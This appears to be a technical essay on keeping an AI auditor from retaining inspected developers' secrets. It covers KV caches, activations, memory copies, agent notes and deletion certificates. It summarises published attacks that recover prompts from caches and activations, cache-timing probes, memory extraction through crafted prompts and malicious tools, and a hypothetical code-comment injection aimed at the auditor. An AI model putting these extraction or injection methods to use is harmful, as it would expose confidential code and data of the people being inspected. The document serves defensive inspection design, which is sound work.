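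On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting too much data. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs after the lawsuit began and kept deleting ChatGPT conversations after the May 2025 order. They also say that it had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20-million sample because the originals were gone. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were looking for a way around proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the request. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful.

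The dispute shows the risk to an inspected party of relying on a provider's stated policy. OpenAI kept data that it had promised to delete, and it may also have deleted data that a court had told it to keep. Its customers could not observe either from outside.

### A stronger remote model or a weaker local one

The offline server in the running example avoids the provider altogether, but its auditor is weaker. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

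The case for the remote model is strongest when the inspected party may be hiding something. A developer can use its own best model to rewrite code to disguise a forbidden training method, and a few months of progress in the auditor's model could determine whether the auditor notices. A stronger model is also better at applying a vague rule, such as a ban on "research that substantially speeds up AI development", which requires judging what a piece of code is for.

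The companies that sell the strongest closed models are among the most likely targets of inspection. If the auditor uses OpenAI's model to inspect Anthropic, it sends Anthropic's training code to a direct competitor. If it uses Anthropic's own model, Anthropic controls the auditor. With an open-weight model, both sides can hold the same weights, check their hash, and test the model for as long as they like before the inspection. Who trained the model still matters, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and a hidden weakness would be hard to find. The local server also needs cleaning, because plain text can stay in the memory of the programs that handled it even when every log is off.

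The parties can measure how much the gap matters by planting known breaches in 100 sets of dummy files and giving them to both models. Suppose the remote model finds 95 and the local one finds 90. If the local model's mistakes were independent, running it three times on each set and counting any alarm would miss only one breach in a thousand. But a model tends to miss the same thing each time, so using two or three different open-weight models would probably help more. Extra runs also raise more false alarms. If one run wrongly flags 2% of honest developers, three independent runs would flag almost 6%.

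The auditor could send a remote model only short excerpts, as the remote mode of a scheme called Agentic Witnessing does, but the few passages that decide the verdict may be the ones a competitor would most like to read. A better approach is to have the strongest remote model write the checklist and invent the practice breaches before the inspection, when there are no secrets to leak, and then have a local model read the real files.

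A remote model makes sense if the developer's engineers already use the same provider's coding assistant on the same code, because the inspection then exposes little new. It may also be the only option if the material runs to millions of tokens and the local model loses track. Neither applies in the running example. Four hundred kilobytes is small enough to read several times, the rule is fairly specific, and the requirement allows one hour for deletion. I expect most developers would accept a few more missed breaches to keep their code off another company's servers, but those misses hurt the inspecting party, so it should see the test results before it agrees.

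## Prompts, caches and activations left on the machine

Even an offline server with every log switched off must load the developer's files into memory for the model to read them. The server then holds the files as plain text in main memory and as lists of numbers in the GPU's memory. Both remain after the auditor gives its verdict, because programs normally just mark memory as free when they finish with it, and the old contents stay until something overwrites them.

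### How large the cache gets

The KV cache is usually the largest leftover. Attention, the part of a language model that looks back at earlier text, runs in several parallel units called heads. For each token, every layer stores one key and one value per key-value head. (In many recent models, several heads share one key-value head to save memory.) The size of the cache in bytes is therefore

tokens × layers × 2 × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

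The 2 counts the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Suppose the auditor's model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and each number takes up 2 bytes. One token then needs

80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

and 100,000 tokens need about 33 GB. The files are only 400 kB, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text it came from. Even a single layer's share is 410 MB.

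Running the auditor without the cache is impractical. To read the files in the same 20 steps as before, the model would have to process all 1,050,000 tokens of the full requests instead of 100,000. Server software therefore tends to keep the cache after each answer, including the last one.

The cache may also leave the GPU. When GPU memory fills up, some server software moves older entries to main memory or disk, and a disk keeps its contents when the power goes off. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that large cloud services deliberately move caches outside the TEE unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow down every answer. An inspection that copied this setup would lose much of the TEE's protection.

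### Getting the text back from the cache

Luo and colleagues showed that someone who has the cache and the model's weights can reconstruct the original text, even though the cache looks like noise to a person. The attacker they consider is the company running the service, which can read the stored cache but can't see inside the GPU while the model runs. An inspecting party that owns the server is in a similar position.

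The best of their three attacks works because a token's cache entry depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker starts with the first token, runs a copy of the model on candidate tokens, and compares the resulting numbers with the stolen ones. The right candidate matches far more closely than the others, so the attacker keeps it and moves on to the next token. A model may have 100,000 or more possible tokens, but the attacker can try the most likely ones first. On a model with one billion parameters, searching only the most likely eighth kept 96.1% of the accuracy and cut the average time per layer from 5.06 seconds to 2.17.

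Luo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using models of one to eight billion parameters. They scored the recovered text from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the original in meaning. With a fixed rule for what counts as a match, the attack scored between 0.45 and 0.92 when the attacker had the same model. A stronger version first feeds known text to the model to learn how close a true match should be. Its scores depend mostly on whether the attacker has the right weights:

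| Model under attack | Attacker's copy | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same model | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | The version before fine-tuning | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 7B, trained separately | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

The attack needs only one layer's cache, so in the running example 410 MB of the 33 GB would be enough. The auditor is an open-weight model that both sides have checked byte for byte, so the inspecting party falls in the top two rows. A secret model would make recovery harder, but then the inspected party couldn't examine the auditor.

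A cruder attack needs no matching. The attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and lets the model generate text. The output scored 0.58 on average, enough to reveal the gist of a conversation. This attack needs every layer of the cache, but Luo and colleagues argue that it would still work if the server had compressed the cache by discarding less important entries.

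Scrambling the cache is not a safe alternative to deleting it. Luo and colleagues proposed a defence called KV-Cloak, which multiplies the cached numbers by secret matrices and shuffles their order within small blocks. *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026) reported an attack that recovered every token from caches protected by KV-Cloak, across eleven models and 3,000 prompts. The attack recovers the tokens without their order, but a language model can then rearrange them into text very close to the original. The attack also identified specific sensitive values with an expected accuracy of 97.5%. A cache that seemed safely scrambled when the inspection ended could therefore become readable a year later.

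### Getting the text back from activations

An inspecting party might want to save some of the auditor's activations, for example to run a monitor that reads them for signs that the model is sabotaging the check. The saved activations would also reveal the files.

Some evidence from caches seems to support the idea that a model's later layers blend the text together until the original words are lost. When Luo and colleagues simply ran the arithmetic backwards, they recovered text from the first layer of some models but almost nothing from the middle and last layers.

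Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard models with random starting weights, trained in the usual way, produce different activations for different texts with probability one, even at the last token alone. They also compared the activations of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no exceptions. In the terms of the deletion requirement, *H*(*S* | *R*, *V*) is zero if the residue *R* contains such activations at full precision, because only one set of files could have produced them.

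Their recovery algorithm works through the text one token at a time, like the attack on caches, but uses the model's gradients to choose which candidates to try. It needs the activations of every token at one layer. On GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates at random took over an hour per prompt. The algorithm also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens without error from each of two larger models, whose weights the researchers had rounded to four bits.

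On the larger of these two models, Llama 3.1 8B, the algorithm needed 549 seconds for 10 tokens. At that rate, a 100,000-token file would take about 64 days on one GPU, and probably longer because each guess builds on more text. A state that wanted a rival's training code could wait that long. It could also try the most likely guesses first, as Luo and colleagues did.

Later attacks also recovered text from activations. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer, and 97.5% when their search considered more candidates. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tested attacks on the deep layers of language models, using medical conversations and coding questions as the secrets. Adding random noise to the activations did not stop the attacks from recovering text close in meaning to the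 originals, even when the noise seriously damaged the model's answers.

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that anyone who stores them should have the same legal duties as someone who stores the text. An inspection agreement can adopt this rule by listing saved activations in the inventory alongside the files.

### Plain text in main memory

An attacker may not need any of these methods, because the server also keeps the text in readable form. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, measured how much of it remains. They built LLAnalyzer to test software that people use to run language models on their own computers, namely the llama.cpp engine and two popular applications, LM Studio and Ollama. They tested four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

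Before each run, LLAnalyzer generates a random marker, checks that it isn't already in the place it will later search, and inserts it into the prompt. The marker contains 122 random bits, so a chance match is practically impossible and any match can be traced to its prompt. This is a more careful version of the made-up word that the parties can use in a rehearsal to check for leftover logs.

The researchers searched the program's memory just after the model had answered and found 13 or 14 plain-text copies of each prompt. They then sent prompts from 12 users through the same running program, one after another. At the end, they could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB. If an inspection left 13 full copies of the files, the server's memory would contain over 5 MB of training code.

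Tracing the copies with a debugger showed that they had several causes. The program receives a request, unpacks it, inserts it into the model's chat format and splits it into tokens, and most of these steps create a new copy. When a piece of text outgrows its space in memory, the program copies it to a larger space and frees the old one. The operating system's standard memory library then keeps the old space for reuse without wiping it.

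Ibrahim and colleagues modified the software to wipe the KV cache and some of the places where text collects. This cut the number of copies from 110 to 78 and the volume from 10.8 MB to 3.35 MB, but prompts from 11 of the 12 users were still recoverable. Finding every other copy was harder than wiping the cache, which worked on all 56 cache cells they inspected and changed the average response time by less than 0.6%. For an inspection, the right measure is the number of users still exposed, because a thief needs only one surviving copy.

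Running part of the model on a GPU didn't keep the text out of main memory, because the processor still handles it before the GPU receives it. With a nine-billion-parameter model partly on the GPU, the researchers found nine markers in main memory after one request. They were still there after ten idle seconds. After two further requests, the researchers could recover all 16 markers inserted by then. When they shut the program down, they found none in the memory it had used, but they caution that this doesn't show the physical memory had been overwritten.

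These were consumer programs, and server software for data centres may leave more or fewer copies. The attacker in the memory tests was an ordinary program running under the same user account, whereas an inspecting party with administrator access could search the whole machine. Both parties can run the marker test in advance on the exact software they plan to use, though a clean result covers only the places they searched.

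In LLAnalyzer's tests, more than 12 million deliberately malformed inputs failed to crash the code that loads model files, which matters if one party supplies the file. Ollama left no markers in the files that the researchers searched, and made no outside connections in 205 monitored sessions. LM Studio, with its default settings, wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where they remained days later. Turning off one setting and restarting the program stopped the logging.

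### Saved conversations and shared caches

A shared server can also leak one user's saved conversations to another. llama.cpp can optionally save the model's state to disk so that a user can resume a conversation later. Ibrahim and colleagues set up two users, each with a valid access key, and had one request the other's saved conversation. The server returned it in all 200 trials because it checked that the key was valid but not that the conversation belonged to the user requesting it.

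The researchers then asked each model to continue the stolen conversation, and it revealed a secret marker in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen revealed the marker every time, Nemotron half the time, and Phi-4 only once in 50 trials. Phi-4's low rate offers little protection, since by then the attacker could already load the other user's state and try different questions. An auditor that inspected two competitors on the same server could expose one to the other in this way, even if its own software wrote no notes.

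Shared caches can also reveal information, because a request that opens with cached text gets a faster answer. In LLAnalyzer's tests, Nemotron's first token took 20 milliseconds when the beginning of the request was cached and 786 when it wasn't. For Gemma, the slowest model, the figures were 318 and 2,998. Cached and uncached times never overlapped for any of the four models, even over an internet connection with a 78-millisecond round trip. In simulations, random network delays began to obscure the difference only when they were well above 100 milliseconds.

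Commercial services have had the same problem. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used timing tests to detect caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

How much an attacker can learn from timing depends on how the server compares texts. *CacheProbe* (2026) describes an attacker who reconstructs a cached prompt token by token, checking after each guess whether the response gets faster. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical against servers that store the cache in blocks, commonly of 16 tokens. The attacker would have to guess a whole block at once, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^80 possible blocks. But an attacker who suspects what the text is can check with one guess. For example, a rival could test whether a developer's files begin with a particular piece of public code if it knew any instructions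 that came before them.

*CachePrune* (2026) notes that the simple defence is to allow cache reuse only within one user's session, which commercial providers dislike because it uses more memory and slows answers. An inspection has only one user, so the restriction has neither drawback there. The parties can also use response time to check the wipe. If they send the same files again afterwards and the answer starts unusually fast, a cache has survived. A slow answer is weaker evidence that no cache remains, because someone could have copied it elsewhere.

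### How a GPU clears its memory

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let one program read data another had left in local memory, a small, fast working area on the chip. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the flaw leaked about 181 MB for each question to a seven-billion-parameter model. An attacker running a program on the same GPU could use this data to reconstruct the model's answer to another user with high accuracy, without special access to that user's session.

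Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends a processor's TEE to the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) analysed this mode on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the messages between Nvidia's driver and the chip. When the driver frees protected GPU memory, it splits the memory into chunks and writes commands to fill each with zeros. It signs the commands with a key it shares with a security processor on the GPU, which checks the signature, overwrites the chunk and signals that it has finished. After the last chunk, the security processor also makes the GPU empty its hardware caches, so that no copy remains there.

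The signature prevents the machine's operator, who is outside the TEE, from altering the wipe commands. But the commands aren't encrypted, so the operator can see when a wipe happens. The signals that report completion have no protection at all, and an operator who forged one could perhaps make the driver treat an unfinished wipe as finished. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. (Attacks on TEEs more generally affect how the parties should set up the run.)

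The driver also wipes the memory only when the software frees it. Server software for language models commonly reserves a large block of GPU memory when it starts and reuses it for successive requests. Ending an inspection inside a running program may therefore leave all 33 GB in place until the program shuts down.

Resetting the GPU is more thorough. The security processor can trigger a reset that deletes the session's encryption keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the rest of the machine can read it. This account draws partly on Nvidia's patents, and the security processor's software is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues could see the driver request a wipe but could not directly observe the chip performing it. An inspected party that relies on the reset is therefore trusting Nvidia's design. The reset also does not erase copies in main memory or on disk.

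### Why cutting out one passage doesn't work

Halfway through an inspection, the auditor may open a file that has nothing to do with the rule it is checking. Under a requirement like the chemical weapons inspectors', it should destroy that material and carry on. The obvious method is to cut the file's entries out of the cache and keep the rest.

Deleting only the file's own cache entries fails because the model computes each entry from all the text up to that point and none after it. Suppose a 200-token file comes after the first 10,000 of 100,000 tokens. The first 10,000 entries are unaffected by the file, but the 89,800 entries after it all depend on it, and deleting the file's 200 entries leaves them unchanged. Removing the file's influence exactly requires running the model again on those 89,800 tokens, which is most of the original work.

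In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared methods that need less computation. They put two statements in a long text, each giving a different number for the same random name, then tried to erase the earlier one and asked the model for the number. Three methods were unreliable: deleting the statement's cache entries and closing the gap, telling the model to ignore the statement, and recomputing 15% of the later entries. Each either did badly from the start or got worse as the text grew towards 32,000 tokens.

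Li and colleagues' own method trains a small add-on to the model that replaces the erased entries with new ones designed to cancel the passage's influence. It gave the right answer almost every time and was far faster than recomputing. This is useful for a chatbot that has read something false, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the later entries still reflect the erased text. For an inspection, the method could make matters worse, because the auditor would behave as if it had forgotten the passage while the cache still carried traces of it. Anyone who guessed the passage could check the guess by running the model with and without it and seeing which version matched the later entries.

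Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, showed how such traces can be recovered even without access to the cache. The test used Kimi Linear, which saves memory by folding much of what it reads into a running summary of fixed size, where a single record no longer has its own entries. Its developers reported that it needs up to 75% less cache than a comparable model. Ramesh gave the model 40 sets of made-up administrative records and tried to delete one record from each. Telling the model to forget the record was the weakest method, and the model still gave the deleted answer in 33 of 40 cases.

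In all 40 cases, hiding the record from the model's attention stopped it from giving the answer. But an examiner who already suspected an answer, and could see the probability the model assigned to it, could still detect the record's influence. The examiner's test scored 0.740, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one model that had read the record and one that never had, the examiner would correctly pick the one that had about 74% of the time. The deletion requirement uses this same test, so hiding the record does not meet it.

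The method that passed saves the model's state before it reads the record, returns to that state, and processes the remaining text again. In all 80 cases Ramesh tried, including 40 used for calibration, every stored number the test checked matched that of a model that had never seen the record. But the replay keeps the model's own later messages unchanged, so if the auditor had already quoted the deleted file in its notes, the quotation would remain.

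Some designs avoid the problem by storing text in separate blocks. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes one such memory, in which deleting a block leaves exactly what would have existed without it. In all 40 conditions, deleting the block that contained a planted fact returned the model's success at finding that fact to its level before the fact was planted. The auditor would need a model adapted to this design, and the model's ordinary cache would still need wiping.

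Reusing part of a cache can also expose a secret from the text before that part. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing cached passages, reports that a model sometimes repeated a name that appeared only before the passage. The saved cache covered only the passage, but the model had computed it after reading the name. The testbed now computes each document's cache separately, with nothing before it.

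The same thing could happen to an auditor that reads a developer's files, then reads the inspection rules, and saves the cache of the rules for next time. If it reads the rules first, their cache entries contain nothing about the files, and keeping them would be safe in principle. But an inspector would have to show that the saved numbers came from the rules alone. Requiring deletion of the whole cache is simpler. The next run then has to process the rules again, which takes a GPU server seconds for a few thousand tokens.

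## Agent memory and notes carried between runs

Agent memory is designed to keep information between runs, whereas caches and stray copies of text are side effects of running a model. Even if an inspection wipes the GPU completely, the auditor's notes can still contain a clear account of the developer's secrets.

One reason to give agents memory is that a model's context has a fixed size. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, puts the limit at 400,000 to a million tokens for models such as GPT-5, and adds that long inputs are expensive and that models often overlook material in the middle of them. The 100,000 tokens in the running example would fit, but a year of a large developer's run logs would not, so the auditor would have to take notes as it read.

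Agents perform worse when they lose those notes partway through a task. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) examined what happens when software deletes parts of coding agents' own records while they work. In one setting, an agent solved 31 tasks when the software deleted a quarter of the material immediately and 69 when it delayed the deletion. Agents sometimes mistook leftover fragments of text for damage to the code and tried to repair it.

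The other reason is that an auditor can learn from past inspections. An auditor that once found a banned training run hidden inside an evaluation script would know to look there next time, but only if it retained something from that inspection.

### One figure, many copies

Suppose the run logs show that training failed whenever more than 23% of the text was synthetic, or written by another model. The developer needed several failed runs to find that limit, which is unrelated to the rule the auditor is checking.

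When the context fills up, agent software commonly has the model summarize the older text and continue from the summary. If the summary mentions that the developer "capped synthetic share at 23%", the figure remains in context after the log line is gone, and it can be copied into each later summary. Ohrimenko showed this kind of persistence with a model that could see only the last five messages of a conversation. After the message giving the user's location had dropped out of view, the location still appeared in a new answer because one of the model's earlier replies had used it.

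The auditor might also save a file for the next run, with a line such as "synthetic share is in the data config, 0.23 at last check". The file is ordinary text and lasts until someone deletes it.

A vector database would store the log line as an embedding, which an attacker could use to check guesses or, with the right software, turn back into approximate text. Deleting an embedding may not remove it from disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 entries from the vector database ChromaDB and then read all 500 back from the file on disk, because the database had only marked them as deleted. From deleted biographies, an off-the-shelf program recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are very different from the text it was trained on. Training code might also be hard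 to recover, at least until someone builds a better program.

A large inspection may also split the work among several copies of the model, called sub-agents. One reads the logs and reports the 23% to a coordinator, which passes it to another that is checking the code. The figure is then in three contexts and perhaps three transcripts. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that private data leaked in such teams at a rate of 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. Limiting the verdict to four words does not restrict the messages between agents.

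*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) adds saved skills and procedures to the things that can outlive their source. An instruction such as "flag any synthetic share above 0.23" contains the secret even though it looks like a method.

### Extracting records from memory

Someone who can open the memory's files needs no special technique to read them. Researchers have also extracted records by talking to the agent.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) attacked two agents built on GPT-4o, one that answered clinicians' questions about health records and one that shopped online. Each stored 200 past requests and loaded the three or four most similar to each new request as examples. The attack prompts contained a pretext for wanting those examples and an instruction to put them somewhere the agent normally writes, such as the shop's search box. Thirty prompts recovered 50 of the 200 requests from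 the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Without the instruction about where to write, the shopping agent revealed only six. Both agents leaked more when they looked up past requests by similarity of spelling rather than meaning.

Commercial services now give each user a separate memory, which blocks this attack. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around the separation that uses a malicious outside tool. Agents often include remembered details in the requests they send to tools, so the tool can collect them. The tool's replies carry instructions that stay in the agent's memory and can restart the theft in later sessions. In simulations with agents built on GPT-5-mini, the tool-based attack extracted 80.0% of the stored records when there was no limit on how often users triggered the tool, and 47.0% when they triggered it only 20 times.

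An offline auditor has no outside tools, but it reads files that the inspected party wrote. If it brings notes about one developer to an inspection at a competitor's site, the competitor could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the auditor to copy those notes into a temporary file.

Shorter notes leak less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in 500 chat histories and tried to get agents to reveal them. The attacks succeeded about 70% of the time when the memory held the raw conversation and under 30% when it held only key facts. Agents with only the key facts still answered ordinary questions almost as well. The test probably understates how much summaries leak, because they tend to drop details like random codes, while a competent summary of the run logs would keep the 23%.

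### Why deleting the source record is not enough

Chen and colleagues also deleted the original messages but kept the summaries. The codes could still be recovered from the summaries in about 20% of cases, the same rate as before. In a test on 50 histories, rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries as well brought the rate to zero.

According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most forgetting methods leave old records in storage and only make them less likely to come up in a search. Some designs keep old versions deliberately. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that retains every revision so that people can audit how the memory changed.

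Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six widely used systems on 135 requests to forget something. They checked whether each system had stored the fact, stopped revealing it even under simple attacks, kept its other memories and could still learn similar facts. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 made-up secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a seven-billion-parameter model write memories of them. They then deleted the secrets and simulated an attacker with every file and every current encryption key, who recovered 70 of the 71. Encrypting each record separately and destroying the keys of the deleted ones cleared the remains on disk, but the attacker still recovered 67 because the model had copied the secrets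 into its notes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had copied the exact secret in 14 of 35 cases, against 60 of 71 for the larger one. A more capable auditor may well write more faithful notes too. Ameur and colleagues also read the code of mem0, a popular memory program, and found that its delete function writes the deleted memory's text into a history table.

A model can still infer a secret after every record that states it has been deleted. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, surrounding each with ordinary messages that together implied it. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret, along with everything derived from them, a model given the surviving evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory design and the model. When the memory system's own model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to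 76% could still be worked out.

Questioning the agent would have understated how much information survived deletion. In one of these setups, the agent answered only 24% of questions about the deleted secrets through its own search, although the surviving records contained enough information to answer 99%. Task success is also a poor test of deletion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the two separately, because an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still shapes its answer.

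### Deleting everything derived from it

Ohrimenko's definition of deletion covers the copies that a model writes. If the model had message *m* in its context when it wrote *m′*, then *m* has tainted *m′*, whether or not *m′* repeats anything from it. Taint also passes along chains, so anything the model writes with *m′* in view is tainted by *m* as well. The set to delete is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m′*) for every *m′* written with *m* in its context

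Deletion is correct if it removes everything in Dep(*m*) from the history and keeps everything else. Software can apply this rule without interpreting the text, because it only has to record which messages it gave the model for each reply.

Ohrimenko built DeLLM, a system that forgets facts when the user asks, and tested it with two small OpenAI models. In a test on facts about invented people, the models correctly answered every question about the facts to be forgotten before the user asked for their deletion. Afterwards, an ordinary model with memory still answered 96% to 98.5% of them correctly, DeLLM answered 2.5%, and a model with no memory answered 1% to 1.7% by guessing. Questions about fictional authors were easier to guess, and DeLLM scored 27.5% and 37.5% on them with the two models, compared with 32.5% and 35% for the models with no memory. One ordinary model improved from 89%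 to 95% after the user asked it to forget, possibly because the request repeated the facts.

Deleting every message that resembles the secret also removes facts the model should keep. When this method matched DeLLM's deletion rate, the model could answer only 25.8% of questions about those facts.

DeLLM shows the model only the five most relevant past messages, which limits how far taint spreads. An auditor reads everything into one context, so everything it writes after opening the first file, including the verdict, is derived from the developer's material. Within one run, the parties can easily handle this by exempting the verdict by name and deleting the rest. Deletion is much harder when notes carry over between runs. If the auditor loads Monday's notes while inspecting a competitor on Tuesday, deleting everything derived from Monday's files would also delete the competitor's verdict.

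Ohrimenko also accepts marking a message as unavailable instead of erasing it. The model can then no longer use the message, but an inspecting party with access to the disk can still read it. Ameur and colleagues protect against this by encrypting each note under a key computed from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. Destroying one source's key makes every note derived from that source unreadable, even in old backups. With this scheme, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. The scheme doesn't protect plain text copied before the deletion, and the record of which notes came from which sources stays readable.

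The scheme also destroys many harmless notes. If the model had *f* source messages in view when it wrote a note, and users delete a random fraction *p* of all messages, the note survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. Deleting 1% of messages destroys about 63% of notes written from 100 messages, but only 4% of notes written from four. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 73.0% for notes based on whole sessions and 3.8% for notes based on four messages.

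A strict inspection agreement requires the auditor to delete every developer's files, so *p* is 1 and no notes remain. The auditor can remember something between runs only if the agreement allows an exception or the memory is kept somewhere other than with the auditor.

### What a deletion certificate covers

A less drastic approach is to remove one record from a working memory and prove, with a deletion certificate, that the removal was done properly. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested one on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The memory consists of the model's stored keys and values, each labelled with the exchange it came from. An added component gives every entry a weight between zero and a fixed cap, and the weights add up to one. To delete an exchange, the software drops its entries and recalculates the other weights.

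The certificate compares the edited memory with an independent recalculation on the surviving entries. Across 32 test questions, their answer probabilities differed by at most 6.48 × 10⁻¹¹ on a measure that is zero for a perfect match, well within the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. This shows that the software carried out the edit correctly, but the surviving entries can still carry traces of the deleted exchange, as they can when a single file is cut out of a cache. Both sides of the comparison contain those traces, so the certificate can't detect them.

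Ramesh therefore also compared the edited memory with one that never stored the record:

| Test | Record deleted | Never stored | Told to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that drew out the exact answer at least once in 200 tries | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Long conversations in which the model disclosed the answer | 15 of 96 | 13 of 96 | 54 of 96 |
| Examiner's score at detecting that the record had been there (0.5 is guessing) | 0.67 (median) | 0.5 by definition | 1.00 |

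The examiner in the last row sees only the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The examiner's score was above 0.5 for all 16 records tested. When Ramesh pooled the records, the score fell to 0.517, so a tester who reported only that figure would have concluded that nothing was left. In a smaller test, deletion also made the old answer nearly six times less likely, on average, than if the model had never stored the record, and an examiner could look for that drop. The method therefore fails the running example's deletion requirement even though the certificate passes. The certificate also doesn't cover transcripts, logs and later messages that repeat the record.

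A deletion certificate can also stop holding when new keys are added. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026) considers entries whose weight is exactly zero. It is easy to prove that removing one changes no current answer, because it contributes nothing. The weights come from fitting a boundary around the stored keys, roughly like drawing the smallest circle that contains a set of points. Suppose the keys are at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). The first two fix the circle, and the third lies just inside it with a weight of zero. If a key is added at (0, −10), the circle has to expand downwards, the third key ends up on its edge, and that key's weight rises to 0.033. An entry left in storage because it had no influence can therefore affect later answers.

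The cap on the weights also limits deletion. With 12 entries and a cap of 1/6, at least six entries must remain for the weights to add up to one, so the software can delete at most six. In the Gemma test, the limit was 30% of the entries, but after an inspection the software has to delete everything the developer supplied. To delete more than the limit allows, it must rebuild the memory from scratch.

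Rounding errors also caused 14 of 80 simulated sequences of deletions and additions to fail, and the update code sometimes returned an invalid memory without reporting an error. All 80 finished once Ramesh added a program that checked each result and recalculated the invalid ones. An inspector should likewise check the memory itself rather than rely on a message that deletion succeeded.

### Three memory policies

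The simplest policy is to carry nothing from one run to the next. The auditor may still take notes while it works, if they are on the inventory and the parties wipe them with everything else. This policy has little downside in the running example, because the files fit in one context. But over many inspections, the auditor will repeat its mistakes, and it can't compare this year's code with last year's. The parties may keep a hash, which shows whether the files have changed but not how.

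The parties need to test whether runs are separate, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been sharing messages. They can adapt the made-up-word rehearsal by planting the word in one dummy inspection and looking for it in the next. They should first check that the auditor knew the word during the first run, because an auditor that overlooked the word could also pass.

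Another policy lets the inspected developer keep the auditor's memory between runs, much as a chemical plant can keep inspectors' photographs locked up. The auditor writes notes at the end of each run, and the developer brings them to the next inspection. The notes describe the developer's own secrets, so letting the developer hold them leaks nothing new. The inspecting party keeps a hash of the notes so it can detect any change.

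The main difficulty is that the notes may show the developer what the auditor looks for. The server could encrypt them with a key that only the inspecting party holds, but then that party, which the developer fears most, could read a stolen copy. The developer could also delete the notes after a bad inspection and claim to have lost them, and the hash could not restore them. If the developer's files trick the auditor into writing down an instruction for its next run, the hash will still match, because the instruction was in the notes when the hash was computed. This policy suits repeated inspections of one developer, but it carries over nothing that would help with inspecting others.

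A third policy keeps only general lessons that both parties have reviewed. "Check the job scheduler's settings as well as the training script" is probably safe to keep, but "expect trouble above 23% synthetic data" is not. This policy is a deliberate exception to Ohrimenko's rule, since the auditor wrote every lesson while it could see the developer's files.

Reviewing lessons one at a time is not enough. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no single supporting message revealed a secret, but together the messages revealed 96% to 99% of the secrets. One lesson might mention a training set of 10 trillion tokens and another a synthetic collection of 2.3 trillion, which would let a reader calculate the synthetic share. Timing can also identify a developer. If the auditor's instructions change after a single inspection, everyone who sees the new version knows whose files prompted the change, so the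 parties should release lessons in batches.

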